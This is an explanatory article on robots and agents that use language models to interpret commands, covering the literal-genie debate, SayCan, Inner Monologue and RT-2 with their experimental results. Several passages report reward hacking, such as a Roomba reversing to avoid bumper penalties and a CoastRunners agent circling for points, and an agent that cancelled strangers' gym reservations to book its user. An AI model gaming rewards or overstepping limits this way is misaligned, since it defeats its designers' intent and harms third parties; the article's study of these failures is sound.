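# Robot and game agents that use pretrained language models to interpret instructions

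## How a language model is connected to a body, and why

Since 2022, engineers have built many robots and game-playing agents that use a pretrained language model to interpret spoken or written instructions. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. Much of that text describes kitchens, tools and habits, so the model learns a good deal about everyday life. But it has no body and produces only words, so engineers have to connect it to a controller that moves an arm or presses the keys of a game.

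A person told to "put the milk away" takes the carton to the fridge rather than the cupboard, keeps it upright, makes sure the cap is on, shuts the door and then stops, even though the speaker mentioned none of this. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, give a similar example: a friend who goes to get you coffee will not come back with raw beans, or with a cup snatched from a stranger. They argue that longer instructions don't solve the problem because the list of caveats is endless. People understand what is meant because they share a situation and a culture with the speaker, and because they can ask questions.

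### The literal genie

The literal-genie worry is that a powerful machine would follow the wording of a command but violate its evident intent. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice in mind, warned that a learning machine playing a war game by badly chosen rules might win on points but sacrifice everything its owners cared about. The best-known modern version is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more probable. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept commands in English, so the user asks for her distance from the building's centre to increase, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids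 explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added restriction leaves other disasters possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that only a genie with all of the user's own standards of judgment would be safe.

Language models gave some people reason to hope that this problem was going away. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued for "language agents", programs that store their goals as sentences and call a language model to plan. They recall an experiment in which researchers wanted a learning agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over. With a language agent, they argue, one could write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense would rule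 out the flip. Matthew Barnett similarly wrote in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, generally does what people intend rather than what they literally say.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reply, in various forms, that a system can understand a command without being motivated to act on its intent. In a preface added in 2024, Yudkowsky insists that his essay was about how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want, and never about what it could understand. MIRI's 2017 research agenda draws an analogy to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not come to abhor contraception as a result.

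Barnett accepts that MIRI never doubted machines would understand people, but he objects that its members also described writing down the goal as hard. A 2017 talk by Soares is good evidence for this. Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things its master cared about. That half of the problem looks easier once a model can supply the missing terms. Barnett leaves open the other half, which is whether anything then acts on them.

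Schneier and Raghavan argue in *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026) that AI still can't grasp the unstated context of a request. They cite an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The model may have missed that the request ruled this out, or it may have been able to say so if asked, but nothing in the agent prompted it to check.

In a robot, this somewhat philosophical dispute becomes a question of how the networks are connected. The network that parses the command and the network that moves the arm may be separate and separately trained, so the second may lack the common sense of the first. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly anticipate this problem. They concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that need know-how, and suggest adding modules that learn narrow skills by trial and error. They also say the future would be much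 less safe if descendants of Gato, a single network that handles text, images and games, manipulated physical objects without first stating a plan in language. Robot builders have since tried both separate modules and single networks.

### Policies, rewards and borrowed models

A robot chooses its actions using a policy, a learned function that takes what the robot observes, usually together with an instruction, and returns the next action. The observation might be a camera image and the action a small movement of the gripper. The robot makes the movement, takes a new image and runs the function again, often several times a second. In symbols, a policy π assigns a probability π(a | o, ℓ) to each action a, given the observation o and the language instruction ℓ.

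One way to obtain a policy is behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task many times while a computer records every image and movement, and someone labels each recording with an instruction. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded movements more probable, by maximising the sum of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all recorded steps, where a is the movement, o the image and ℓ the instruction. The sum has no term for the purpose of the task. If every recording with a milk carton in view ends at the fridge, a policy that responds only to the sight of a carton will fit the data as well as one that responds to the words "put the milk away".

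Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error. The designer writes a reward, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward can be a poor measure of what the designer wants. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards.

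Reinforcement learning also produces a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come if the robot carries on from its present state. In a common set-up, the reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay. The expected future reward is then 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), so the value function estimates the chance of success. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses this estimate as a measure of whether a robot can do something at this moment. The value for "pick up the milk" should be high when the gripper is next to the carton and close to zero in an empty corridor.

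Neither method gives a robot much general knowledge, because robot data are scarce. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) note in *RT-2* that the most capable pretrained models learn from billions of words and images from the web, and they think it unlikely that anyone will soon collect robot data on that scale. Engineers therefore borrow a pretrained model. It may be a language model that handles only text, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, for example, a VLM can name the fridge. If engineers train a VLM further so that it outputs actions, the result is a vision-language-action model (VLA). The pretrained network inside a larger system like these is called its backbone.

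Further training on robot data may damage the knowledge that made the pretrained backbone useful. One common precaution is co-training, in which engineers mix robot or game data with the kind of image and text data used in pretraining.

### Three ways to make the connection

In the first arrangement, the language model chooses among skills, which are short learned behaviours with verbal labels such as "pick up the sponge". The model acts as a planner, breaking a command into a sequence of shorter ones. To put away the milk, it might start with "find the milk", "pick up the milk" and "go to the fridge". A lower-level controller, called a policy, carries out each step. SayCan, described by Ahn and colleagues, works this way. The plan is in plain words that anyone can read, but Brohan and colleagues point out that the controllers in such designs don't benefit from the language model's web knowledge.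 The controller works only from its own training and the skill's label, even if the planner's knowledge includes the need to keep an open carton upright.

A VLA such as RT-2 removes that division. The same network takes in the image and the command and outputs the movements, so in principle anything it learned about milk can affect how it tilts the gripper. However, there may be no written plan to check, and the robot data still limit what the arm can do. According to Brohan and colleagues, web knowledge lets their model use its physical skills in new ways but does not add new skills. The model may recognise a screw cap in a photograph but be unable to turn one. Some newer systems put a planner on top of a VLA, which restores both the readable plan and the division.

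The language model can also write the reward function instead of controlling the robot directly, as in Eureka and Language to Rewards. Given "put the milk away", it might write a short program that gives a reward for the carton being inside the fridge, for its being upright and for the door being shut. A policy then learns by trial and error to earn that reward. This is close to the Outcome Pump with a better-informed user. The model's common sense goes into the program once, before the robot moves, and the policy learns nothing about whatever the program omits. Engineers also use pretrained models for smaller jobs, such as identifying objects or judging from video whether a task succeeded, but these three connections determine how a command becomes movement.

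### Five places to lose the milk

The first mistake an agent can make is to misread the goal. In "put away", "away" means the fridge for milk, the cupboard for flour and perhaps the bin for an empty carton. A system that takes the word to mean "out of sight" may put the milk in a cupboard. Pretrained models help most with this step, because text about households often mentions keeping milk in the fridge.

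Planning can fail even when the goal is right. The plan may tell the robot to place the carton before the fridge is open, or leave out closing the door. It may also make sense for someone else but not for the robot. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a language model that, when asked how a robot would bring an apple, may suggest going to a nearby store to buy one. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, but it is useless for a robot with a fixed set of kitchen skills.

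The next step is the hand-off, where the planner's output becomes the policy's input. If the planner outputs "stand the milk upright in the door shelf with the cap on" and the nearest skill is labelled "place the milk in the fridge", the policy's instruction omits the shelf, the cap and the word "upright". A more detailed phrase may not help if the policy was not trained on it. In a VLA without a written plan, the equivalent step happens in the network's internal activations, where it is much harder to see which details have been lost.

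The robot then has to act, and some failures at this stage are common in robotics, such as the gripper closing too early or the carton slipping. A less obvious failure is that the policy responds to the scene and not to the instruction. If its training recordings mostly show people pouring milk at this counter, it may start to pour regardless of what the planner sent.

Finally, the system must decide when the task is finished. In SayCan, the language model ends the sequence by choosing "done"; in RT-2, the network outputs a termination command alongside its movement commands. A robot can stop too soon, leaving the fridge door open, or fail to stop at all. An agent trained to maximize reward may also repeat part of a task instead of finishing it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an agent in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* that collected points by repeatedly hitting the same targets in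 a small lagoon and never finished the race. Similarly, a robot rewarded each time milk entered the fridge could learn to keep taking it out and putting it back.

### Misreading and fumbling

These mishaps are of two kinds. In an interpretation failure, the agent pursues something other than what the command meant, such as putting the milk in the cupboard or pouring it. In an execution failure, the agent pursues the right goal but fails to achieve it, as when the carton slips on the way to the fridge. An observer sometimes has trouble telling the two apart. A robot that picks up the juice may have lost the word "milk" while interpreting the command, or it may have mistaken the juice carton for the milk.

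Only some interpretation failures are genie-like. Schneier and Raghavan exclude plain errors, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, and reserve the term for cases where the system tries to comply but does so in a way no reasonable person would accept. They include cases where the system completes the task but damages everything nearby. A household example would be a robot that shelves the milk and sweeps the eggs onto the floor, which a test that checks only where the milk ends up would count as a success. Execution failures provide very little evidence about the literal-genie worry, because a robot's inability to hold a carton does not show that it would have respected its owner's wishes if it could.

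Most robotics papers nevertheless report a success rate, the share of trials in which the task came out right. Leaving lucky accidents aside, that number is a product:

P(success) = P(right aim) × P(completion, given the right aim)

Two robots can each put the milk away in 60 trials out of 100 but fail for different reasons. Suppose one always heads for the fridge but drops the carton 40 times, while the other never drops it but takes it to the cupboard 40 times because it has misread the command. The first robot needs to grip better. More gripping practice would make the second robot move more smoothly, but it would still take the milk to the wrong place.

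If the milk is the only object on the counter and the fridge is already open, a policy that ignores the instruction can still score 100 per cent by luck. A swapped-instruction test can detect this. The experimenter keeps the scene the same and changes the command, say from "put the milk away" to "bring me the milk". If the robot puts the carton in the fridge both times, it was not following the command.

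## SayCan: a language model chooses among learned skills

SayCan is one of the simplest ways to join a language model to a set of separately trained skills. A team at Google built it in 2022 for an Everyday Robots machine with a mobile base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper, which fetched and carried things in an office kitchen. The team wanted to use a language model's knowledge of everyday life without its tendency to propose things that a robot can't do. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) gives two language models' replies to "I spilled my drink, can you help?" GPT-3 suggested a vacuum cleaner, and FLAN, a smaller model that Google had trained to answer instructions, apologised for the spill. Given much the same request, SayCan's robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the user.

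### Choosing the next step

A language model can continue a text, but it can also rate a continuation that somebody else supplies. SayCan relies on the rating. Its designers write a list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple", and the robot then works through a loop:

1. A program places the user's command in a scripted dialogue, after 17 worked examples of commands and correct plans, and opens the robot's reply with "I would: 1."
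2. The language model rates every label on the list as the next words of that reply.
3. For every label, another function estimates the chance that the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers and picks the label with the highest product.
5. The robot carries out that skill, the program adds the label to the reply, and the loop starts again. It ends when "done" has the highest product.

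Write i for the user's command, s for the present state of the robot and kitchen, and ℓ for a label. The score is then:

score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | i, steps so far) × p(success | s, ℓ)

Ahn and colleagues call the chance of success an affordance, a term from psychology for what a situation allows someone to do. In the name SayCan, "Say" refers to the language model's estimate of what would help, and "Can" refers to what the robot is able to do.

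SayCan multiplies the two scores because it assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress on the command, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with a probability equal to the chance that it was the right skill to try. The language model's rating serves as an estimate of that chance. The estimate is imperfect because the rating measures how likely a string of words is, which depends on things unrelated to the kitchen. The team found that a misspelt label, or "a" in place of "an", could distort the scores, and that a prompt with too many examples about apples skewed the ratings of apples.

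An invented example shows how the two factors can pull against each other. A user has spilled a drink and asked for something to wipe it up. The robot has already carried out "find a sponge" and is standing in front of it, and SayCan does not repeat a skill that it has just completed. A bottle half hides the sponge, so the grasp looks difficult. With made-up numbers, the two leading labels might score as follows:

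| Label | Language model's rating | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| "find an apple" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The robot drives towards the apple. The language model interpreted the command correctly and rated the sponge four times as highly, but the apple was so much easier to find that the program chose it anyway. If the sponge's chance of success had been 0.23 instead of 0.20, the program would have chosen the sponge. The mistake may also affect later steps, because the program adds "find an apple" to the reply, and the language model then rates the next labels as continuations of a plan that includes an apple.

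The choice is defensible if the goal is to maximize the chance of making progress, since 9% is better than 8%. But the formula ignores the consequences of being wrong. A failed grasp wastes a few seconds, while successfully fetching an apple brings the user something that doesn't help and leaves the table wet.

### Where the numbers and the movements come from

The main text describes the chance of success as a value function learned by reinforcement learning, but the appendix shows that only the "pick up" skills used such a function in the main experiments. The team trained it in a simulator and then rescaled its output, treating a raw value of 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain, limits they chose by trial. The sponge's rescaled value of 0.20 corresponds to a raw value of 0.26. A raw value of 0.2675 would have tied it with the apple, so small calibration errors can change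 what the robot does.

The other scores were simpler. "Find" and "go to" were scored by distance, on a scale of up to 100 metres, so their scores barely changed from one end of a kitchen to the other. The team also assumed that the robot knew where everything was, so "find an apple" meant driving to stored coordinates. "Put down" always scored 1.0, because the team expected the language model to propose it only after a pick-up. "Done" always scored 0.1, so that the robot would stop if nothing else was feasible.

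The robots learned picking movements through behaviour cloning. Over 11 months, people steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations, and the team added 12,000 successful autonomous runs. Human raters removed recordings in which the robot hit something or disturbed objects unrelated to the task. The unstated requirement that a robot fetching a sponge should not knock over the glasses therefore came from filtering the training data, not from the language model.

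At the hand-off, the picking policy receives only the label and the camera image, never the user's sentence.

### 101 commands in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 commands in seven families, with 15 objects and five locations. They drew ideas for the commands from online workers, people in the office kitchen and existing benchmarks. The language model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Three people judged each plan (the sequence of skills the system chose), and three watched the robot and judged whether it had achieved the task. A majority decided each judgment. Scoring the plan and the execution separately is unusually helpful here because it nearly separates interpretation failures from execution failures.

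The team ran the commands in a mock kitchen, where the robots had learned their skills, and in the real office kitchen it imitated. The table gives the percentage of successes for planning, then for execution. The last column gives the planning percentage in the mock kitchen when the language model chose skills without affordance scores.

| Family | Example | Mock kitchen | Real kitchen | Plan without affordances |
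|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | "Let go of the coke can" | 100 / 100 | 93 / 87 | 73 |
| Abstract nouns (15) | "Bring me a fruit" | 67 / 47 | 60 / 40 | 53 |
| Abstract verbs (15) | "Restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 100 / 93 | 93 / 73 | 87 |
| Structured language (15) | "Move the rice chips to the far counter" | 93 / 87 | 93 / 47 | 93 |
| Present state (11) | "Put the coke on the counter", from various starting points | 64 / 55 | 64 / 55 | 18 |
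| Crowd-sourced (15) | "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one" | 87 / 87 | 73 / 60 | 67 |
| Long tasks (15) | "Bring me an apple, a coke, and water bottle" | 73 / 47 | 73 / 47 | 67 |
| All (101) | | 84 / 74 | 81 / 60 | 67 |

The real-kitchen figures for each instruction family add up to 80 good plans and 59 good executions, slightly below the published totals. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

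The system interpreted instructions about as well in the unfamiliar real kitchen as in the mock one, but carried them out less reliably. Its planning success rate fell from 84 to 81 per cent, and its execution success rate fell from 74 to 60 per cent. If the robot never succeeded with a wrong plan, it completed 88 per cent of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74 per cent in the real one. With structured commands, which spell out what to move and where, the robot failed to carry out half of its correct plans there.

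The gap between planning and execution was even wider for tasks involving drawers. The team added skills for opening, closing and filling a drawer and tried 21 commands. Every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33 per cent of them, usually because it hadn't opened the drawer far enough or didn't close it completely. It hid a 7up can in the drawer in 83 per cent of attempts but restocked a coke, which needs much the same movements, in only 17 per cent. The affordance score didn't reflect these difficulties because the team had replaced the learned value function for drawers with a rule that every drawer skill was possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer.

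Some of the successful plans depended on meaning that the words only implied. When a user who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple. Another command mentioned a spilled coke and asked for something to clean it up, and the robot brought a sponge rather than a coke. Changing the language made little difference, with correct plans for eight of nine commands in Chinese, French or Spanish. These results are encouraging but limited evidence against the picture of AI as a literal genie. The raters judged whether the robot achieved the task, so they would not necessarily have noted if it broke something on the way.

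### What each part contributed

Removing the affordance scores reduced correct planning from 84 to 67 per cent. In another variant, the language model wrote its steps freely and a program matched each one to the most similar label on the list, which gave 74 per cent. The language model could therefore plan correctly for most commands without any estimate of what the robot could do at that moment. Adding the affordance scores halved planning errors, from 33 per cent of commands to 16. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that affordances nearly double performance over ungrounded baselines.

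Replacing PaLM with FLAN lowered the planning success rate to 70 per cent and the execution success rate to 61 per cent. The arm therefore carried out 87 per cent of the correct plans, almost the same share as with PaLM, so PaLM's advantage came mostly from better plans. Without affordances, PaLM's planning score rose from 38 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 72 per cent with 62 billion, but only to 74 per cent with 540 billion.

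In the most extreme test, the team removed the planner and gave each command directly to the cloned policy. The policy failed all 101 commands, including the 15 that called for a single skill. When a program first matched each command to the nearest known label or sequence of labels, the policy completed 60 per cent of the single-skill commands but none of the others. This is strong evidence that the policy couldn't interpret everyday requests, but it doesn't show that no policy could. This one had learned from short labels, so a command such as "I like fruits, can you bring me something I'd like?" was unlike anything in its training.

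### How the plans went wrong

The language model caused 65 per cent of the planning errors, and the affordance scores caused the other 35 per cent. Of every 100 commands in the mock kitchen, about ten failed because of the language model, six because of the affordance scores and another ten because of failed movements. Both kinds of planning error lead the robot to choose a wrong step. But in an affordance error, the language model may have rated the right step highest, as with the sponge and the apple, and multiplying by the affordance scores then put another step ahead of it.

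On long tasks, most failures came from stopping early. The robot brought one object, then chose "done" before fetching the other. This happened even though "done" had an affordance of only 0.1, so the language model had to rate it about ten times as high as a skill with an affordance near 1 for the robot to choose it. Sometimes the affordances prevented early stopping, as in one task that called for two sodas, where they kept the robot from stopping after the first can. The worked examples in the prompt also mattered a great deal. In a text-only simulation with 50 commands, the system produced a correct plan that ended properly for 10 per cent of commands with no examples, 64 per cent with one example and 88 per cent with all 17.

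The system also had trouble with negation, and a request for "a snack that isn't an apple" could lead it to choose an apple. Ahn and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of language models, and mentioning the apple may have made labels containing "apple" more probable. The system also struggled with indirect descriptions, such as a drink with caffeine, and did worse with unfamiliar nouns (67 per cent) than with unfamiliar verbs (100 per cent). The authors attribute this difference to the number of options, since there were 20 objects and places but only six verbs.

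These errors violate even the literal wording of the instructions, so they don't much resemble those of an overly literal genie. Such a genie would avoid the apple if asked for a snack that isn't an apple, and would bring two sodas if asked for two.

Tasks that depended on the robot's present state had a planning rate of only 64 per cent. The team gave the same command, such as to put the coke can down on the far counter, when the robot was with the user, at the table, or already at the counter with the can in its gripper. The right next step differed each time, but the language model received only text, so information about the scene entered the decision through the affordances. Without them, the planning rate on these tasks fell to 18 per cent, or two commands out of 11. With them, the rate was the same whether the language model was PaLM or FLAN, which fits the team's finding that mistaken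 affordances caused most of these failures.

The team fixed some of the language errors with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The modified system adds this one-sentence explanation to the dialogue, then rates the labels as before. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the labels for lime soda then scored highest. It also chose multigrain chips for a user who found the last snack too small. Google's *Making robots more helpful with language* also describes a request for a snack and "something to wash it down with", which the model correctly took to mean a drink.

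However, the paper shows only a few successful examples and gives no success rate for this version. The new prompt also listed all the objects and locations in the scene, and one of its worked examples was a request for something that isn't a fruit. Any of these changes could have helped with negation. The explanation changed only the language model's ratings, so it did not correct wrong affordance scores.

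### What a menu can and cannot express

The language model can only rate the labels of the robot's skills, so it can't send the robot to a shop or tell it to use a vacuum cleaner the robot doesn't have. Ichter and Hausman present this as a safety benefit, along with the user's ability to see why the robot chose an option by looking at its two scores. Both are advantages for a robot near people. If a dangerous action has no label, the model can't select it even if it misreads a command.

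The protection applies to individual skills, not to their combined effect. One test command was to throw away all the items on the table. A robot could follow it by throwing away someone's unfinished lunch, using only approved skills. The language model might encode enough common sense to favor pausing, but the list of skills has no option to pause.

The menu also has no labels for manner or conditions, such as keeping the milk upright, and the robot can't explain that a request is impossible. The designers gave "done" its small affordance to make the robot stop when no skill was feasible, so the same label can mean that the task is finished or that the robot has run out of options. The robot also can't ask the user a question, although later systems such as KnowNo add this ability.

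Adding skills helps only up to a point. Each new skill needs a policy, a way of estimating its chance of success, and usually an example in the prompt. The language model must also rate every skill's label at every step. With 20 objects and 20 places to put them, "put X on Y" requires 400 labels, and adding "gently" or "upright" as options would triple that number.

*Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) identifies this fixed list as a limitation of SayCan and builds the command word by word instead. The system multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next word by a score for how well the resulting partial command suits the scene. For example, "pick up" scores well if the robot can pick up anything at all, and the score falls if the next word names an object that is out of reach. The scores can also reflect safety rules or a user's preferences. The finished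 command then goes to a policy that accepts free-form language. The planner can therefore give a much wider range of commands, provided that the policy has learned the extra words.

### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

Another weakness of SayCan is that the program adds each finished skill's label to the plan whether or not the skill worked. If the gripper misses the sponge, the plan still includes "pick up the sponge", and the natural next step is to bring the sponge to the user. The affordance scores may reflect the failure, but the language model has no record of it.

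In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), the system adds a short note to the dialogue after each skill, reporting whether the skill succeeded or which objects are in view. The language model then rates the skill labels with the note in its prompt, and it needs no further training.

The worked examples in the two prompts show the difference. Both include a user who has finished a drink and wants the robot to throw it away. In SayCan's example, the plan begins with finding a Sprite can, although the user never said what the drink was. In the newer example, the robot also tries the Sprite, but the prompt then includes a note that the only object in view is a coke, and the plan switches to the coke. The researchers wrote both examples as demonstrations for the language model, so they don't record what a robot did.

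The team trained a vision model to produce the success notes in the kitchen by comparing camera images from before and after a skill and estimating whether it worked. To reduce false reports of success, a second model predicted from the same images which skill the robot had performed, and the system counted a success only if the prediction matched the chosen skill. A person supplied the list of visible objects.

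The researchers compared the versions in 120 trials on a smaller set of kitchen tasks, and in some trials they deliberately interfered to make a skill fail. Over all the trials, SayCan completed 30.8 per cent of the tasks. Adding success notes raised this to 48.7 per cent, and adding the list of objects as well raised it to 60.4 per cent. The versions differed most when the researchers interfered. In those trials, SayCan completed 12.5 per cent of the tasks that involved only handling objects and none of those that involved driving around or using drawers. With both kinds of note, it completed 33.3 per cent of the handling tasks, 75 per cent of the driving tasks and 44.4 per cent of the drawer tasks. Each of these percentages comes from few trials, so the exact values mean little, but SayCan's near-complete failure is easy to explain, since it had no explicit way to decide to try again.

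The 60.4 per cent also depends on a person who sees every object. When the team tried two automatic object detectors on ten kitchen runs, the more accurate one missed 28 per cent of the objects. False reports of failure from the vision model made the robot repeat a step unnecessarily, and false reports of success made it carry on without the object. The language model also sometimes proposed skills with objects that weren't there, despite the notes.

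A tabletop simulation in the same paper gives a fairer test of a policy that receives the whole command. The researchers trained the policy on 20,000 demonstrations of complete tasks, such as putting all the blocks in a particular bowl. On that task it succeeded in 32 per cent of trials by itself and in 94 per cent when the simulator told it when to stop, so much of its trouble with familiar tasks was that it didn't know when it had finished. The language-model planner with its best feedback succeeded in 56 per cent. When the command was new, for instance to put the blocks in bowls of matching colours, the policy never succeeded and the planner succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. The language model therefore helped most with commands that the policy hadn't been trained on.

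Feedback also let people correct a plan midway. In one demonstration, the user asked for any two blocks in a purple bowl, and the robot failed to lift a block that the researchers had made too heavy. When told the block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. In another version, the model could ask the user questions. In one example from that version's prompt, a robot is clearing food from a table when the user says to leave the lime soda because they haven't finished it, and the robot puts the can back down. Huang and colleagues caution that such abilities were inconsistent when the prompt contained no similar example, and that better reasoning cannot make up for skills the robot lacks.

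Google's later robots still divide planning from movement but no longer rely on a list of separate skills. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a reasoning model with a general vision-language-action model, and Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes the same division in Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026.

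## RT-2: one model reads the command and moves the arm

In SayCan, the controller received only a short label and a camera image. A better controller made the arm more dependable but still received only those inputs. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, trained a new policy on about 130,000 demonstrations and used it as SayCan's controller. The robot completed 67 per cent of 15 long tasks in each of two office kitchens. SayCan's earlier type of policy, retrained on the same data, completed 53 per cent in the kitchen that resembled its training rooms and 13 per cent in the other.

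In 2023 many of the same researchers, now at Google DeepMind, introduced RT-2, a vision-language-action model that turns a command and an image into movement without the label in between.

### Writing a movement as eight numbers

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks on a fixed list. An arm needs distances and angles. RT-2 converts between them with a scheme from RT-1, which divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, numbered here from 0 to 255. If a quantity can vary from L to H, a value v falls into bin

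k = ⌊256 × (v − L) / (H − L)⌋

(the brackets mean "round down"; the top value, H, goes into bin 255). To move the arm, a program turns the bin number back into a value near the middle of the bin:

v ≈ L + (k + 0.5) × (H − L) / 256

An action consists of eight such integers. Brohan and colleagues give the example "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255", which a version of RT-2 should produce for a hungry user. The table shows what each integer means. Its distances and angles are illustrative, based on an assumed limit of 10 cm of movement and 45 degrees of rotation in either direction per step.

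| Number | What it controls | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or stop | Presumably "continue" |
| 128 | Movement along x | 0.4 mm forwards along the axis |
| 124 | Movement along y | 2.7 mm backwards along the axis |
| 136 | Movement along z | 6.6 mm forwards along the axis |
| 121 | Rotation about x | −2.3 degrees |
| 158 | Rotation about y | +10.7 degrees |
| 111 | Rotation about z | −5.8 degrees |
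| 255 | Gripper extension | One end of the gripper's range |

The first number is a flag. If it means "stop", the robot ignores the other seven. All the complete published examples start with 1 and accompany a movement the robot was about to make, so 1 probably means "continue".

The whole string therefore describes only a small shift and twist of the hand, and the model writes a new string for each picture. The largest version of RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, too many for a computer on the robot, so it runs on a cluster of Google's chips and sends back one to three actions per second. A version with 5 billion parameters produces about five actions per second. At three actions per second, a ten-second grasp takes 30 strings, and the model reads the command again for each one.

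The team built RT-2 on two existing Google models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so the team represented each bin number with its own token. PaLM-E, which is based on the language model in SayCan, had no such set, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent movements.

The model writes the eight tokens one at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. With o for the image, ℓ for the command and t₁ to t₈ for the tokens, the log-probability of an action a is

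log π(a | o, ℓ) = Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, o, ℓ)

where k runs from 1 to 8. Training the model to predict the next token in a recorded action is therefore a form of behaviour cloning. It has a slightly odd side effect, because tokens are categories. If the demonstrator's movement fell into bin 136, training gives the model no more credit for guessing 137 than for guessing 12. The model has to learn from the data that 136 and 137 are almost the same movement.

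RT-2 also has to give the robot a usable answer every time, so the program restricts the model to valid action tokens when the prompt is a robot task. The model can use its whole vocabulary when the prompt is an ordinary question about a picture.

This restriction is practical, but it prevents the standard RT-2 from answering a command with words. Suppose someone asks for something impossible and the unrestricted model would put 99 per cent of its probability on a reply such as "I can't do that". The program discards those words and chooses among the action tokens that share the remaining 1 per cent. The arm then moves unless the model chooses the stop flag. The training recordings would not teach it to use the flag for impossible requests, since they contain only successful demonstrations and the flag marks their end.

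### Kitchen recordings and pictures from the web

RT-2's robot data came from RT-1. People had guided 13 robots through tasks in office kitchens over 17 months, and each recording had a short written instruction made of a verb and one or more nouns, such as "place water bottle upright". The published list, in Brohan and colleagues, has 735 instructions:

| Skill | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 337 |
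| Take an object out of a container and put it on the counter | 162 |
| Pick up an object | 130 |
| Put an object into a container | 84 |
| Stand an object upright | 8 |
| Knock an object over | 8 |
| Open or close a drawer | 6 |

About 97 per cent of the instructions are to pick something up, move it or put it somewhere, and their wording varies mostly in the nouns.

The web data are far broader. Most come from a collection of about a billion image-text pairs, which Google selected from ten billion pairs in 109 languages. The rest include captions and questions about pictures. During co-training, robot data made up about 50 per cent of the mixture for the PaLI-X version and about 66 per cent for the PaLM-E version.

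One training example might pair a picture of a donkey in a street with a question about what is happening, and the answer is a sentence. Another might pair a picture of a kitchen counter with a question about what action the robot should take to pick up a can, and the answer is eight numbers. The same network trains on both. No robot recording shows the arm moving something towards a donkey, so if RT-2 can follow such a command, it has combined what it learned from the two kinds of data.

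### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar surroundings

The team ran about 6,000 trials in all. They first compared RT-2 with RT-1 on more than 200 tasks from the training data, then on over 280 mostly pick-and-place tasks with new objects, backgrounds or environments. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a slash between the easy and hard versions of each new condition.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) |
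|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| New objects | 31 / 43 | 84 / 76 | 70 / 62 |
| New backgrounds | 71 / 9 | 75 / 71 | 96 / 48 |
| New environments | 26 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 63 / 35 |
| Average of the new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

On familiar tasks, the pretrained models made almost no difference. RT-1 already succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with only 35 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the larger RT-2. The pretrained models helped when something in the scene was new. The easier new environment was a kitchen sink, and the harder one was an office desk with monitors, where even RT-2 failed in about two thirds of trials.

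RT-1 had no vision-language pretraining, but it used an image network that had learned to classify photographs and a separate network that had learned to represent sentences. In their own tests, Brohan and colleagues found that it carried out 76 per cent of 21 new instructions that combined familiar verbs and objects in unfamiliar ways. It could therefore pick up an apple without a demonstration of that exact instruction, if other demonstrations had included apples. It was less prepared for objects that were missing from the demonstrations, such as an egg separator or a catnip toy.

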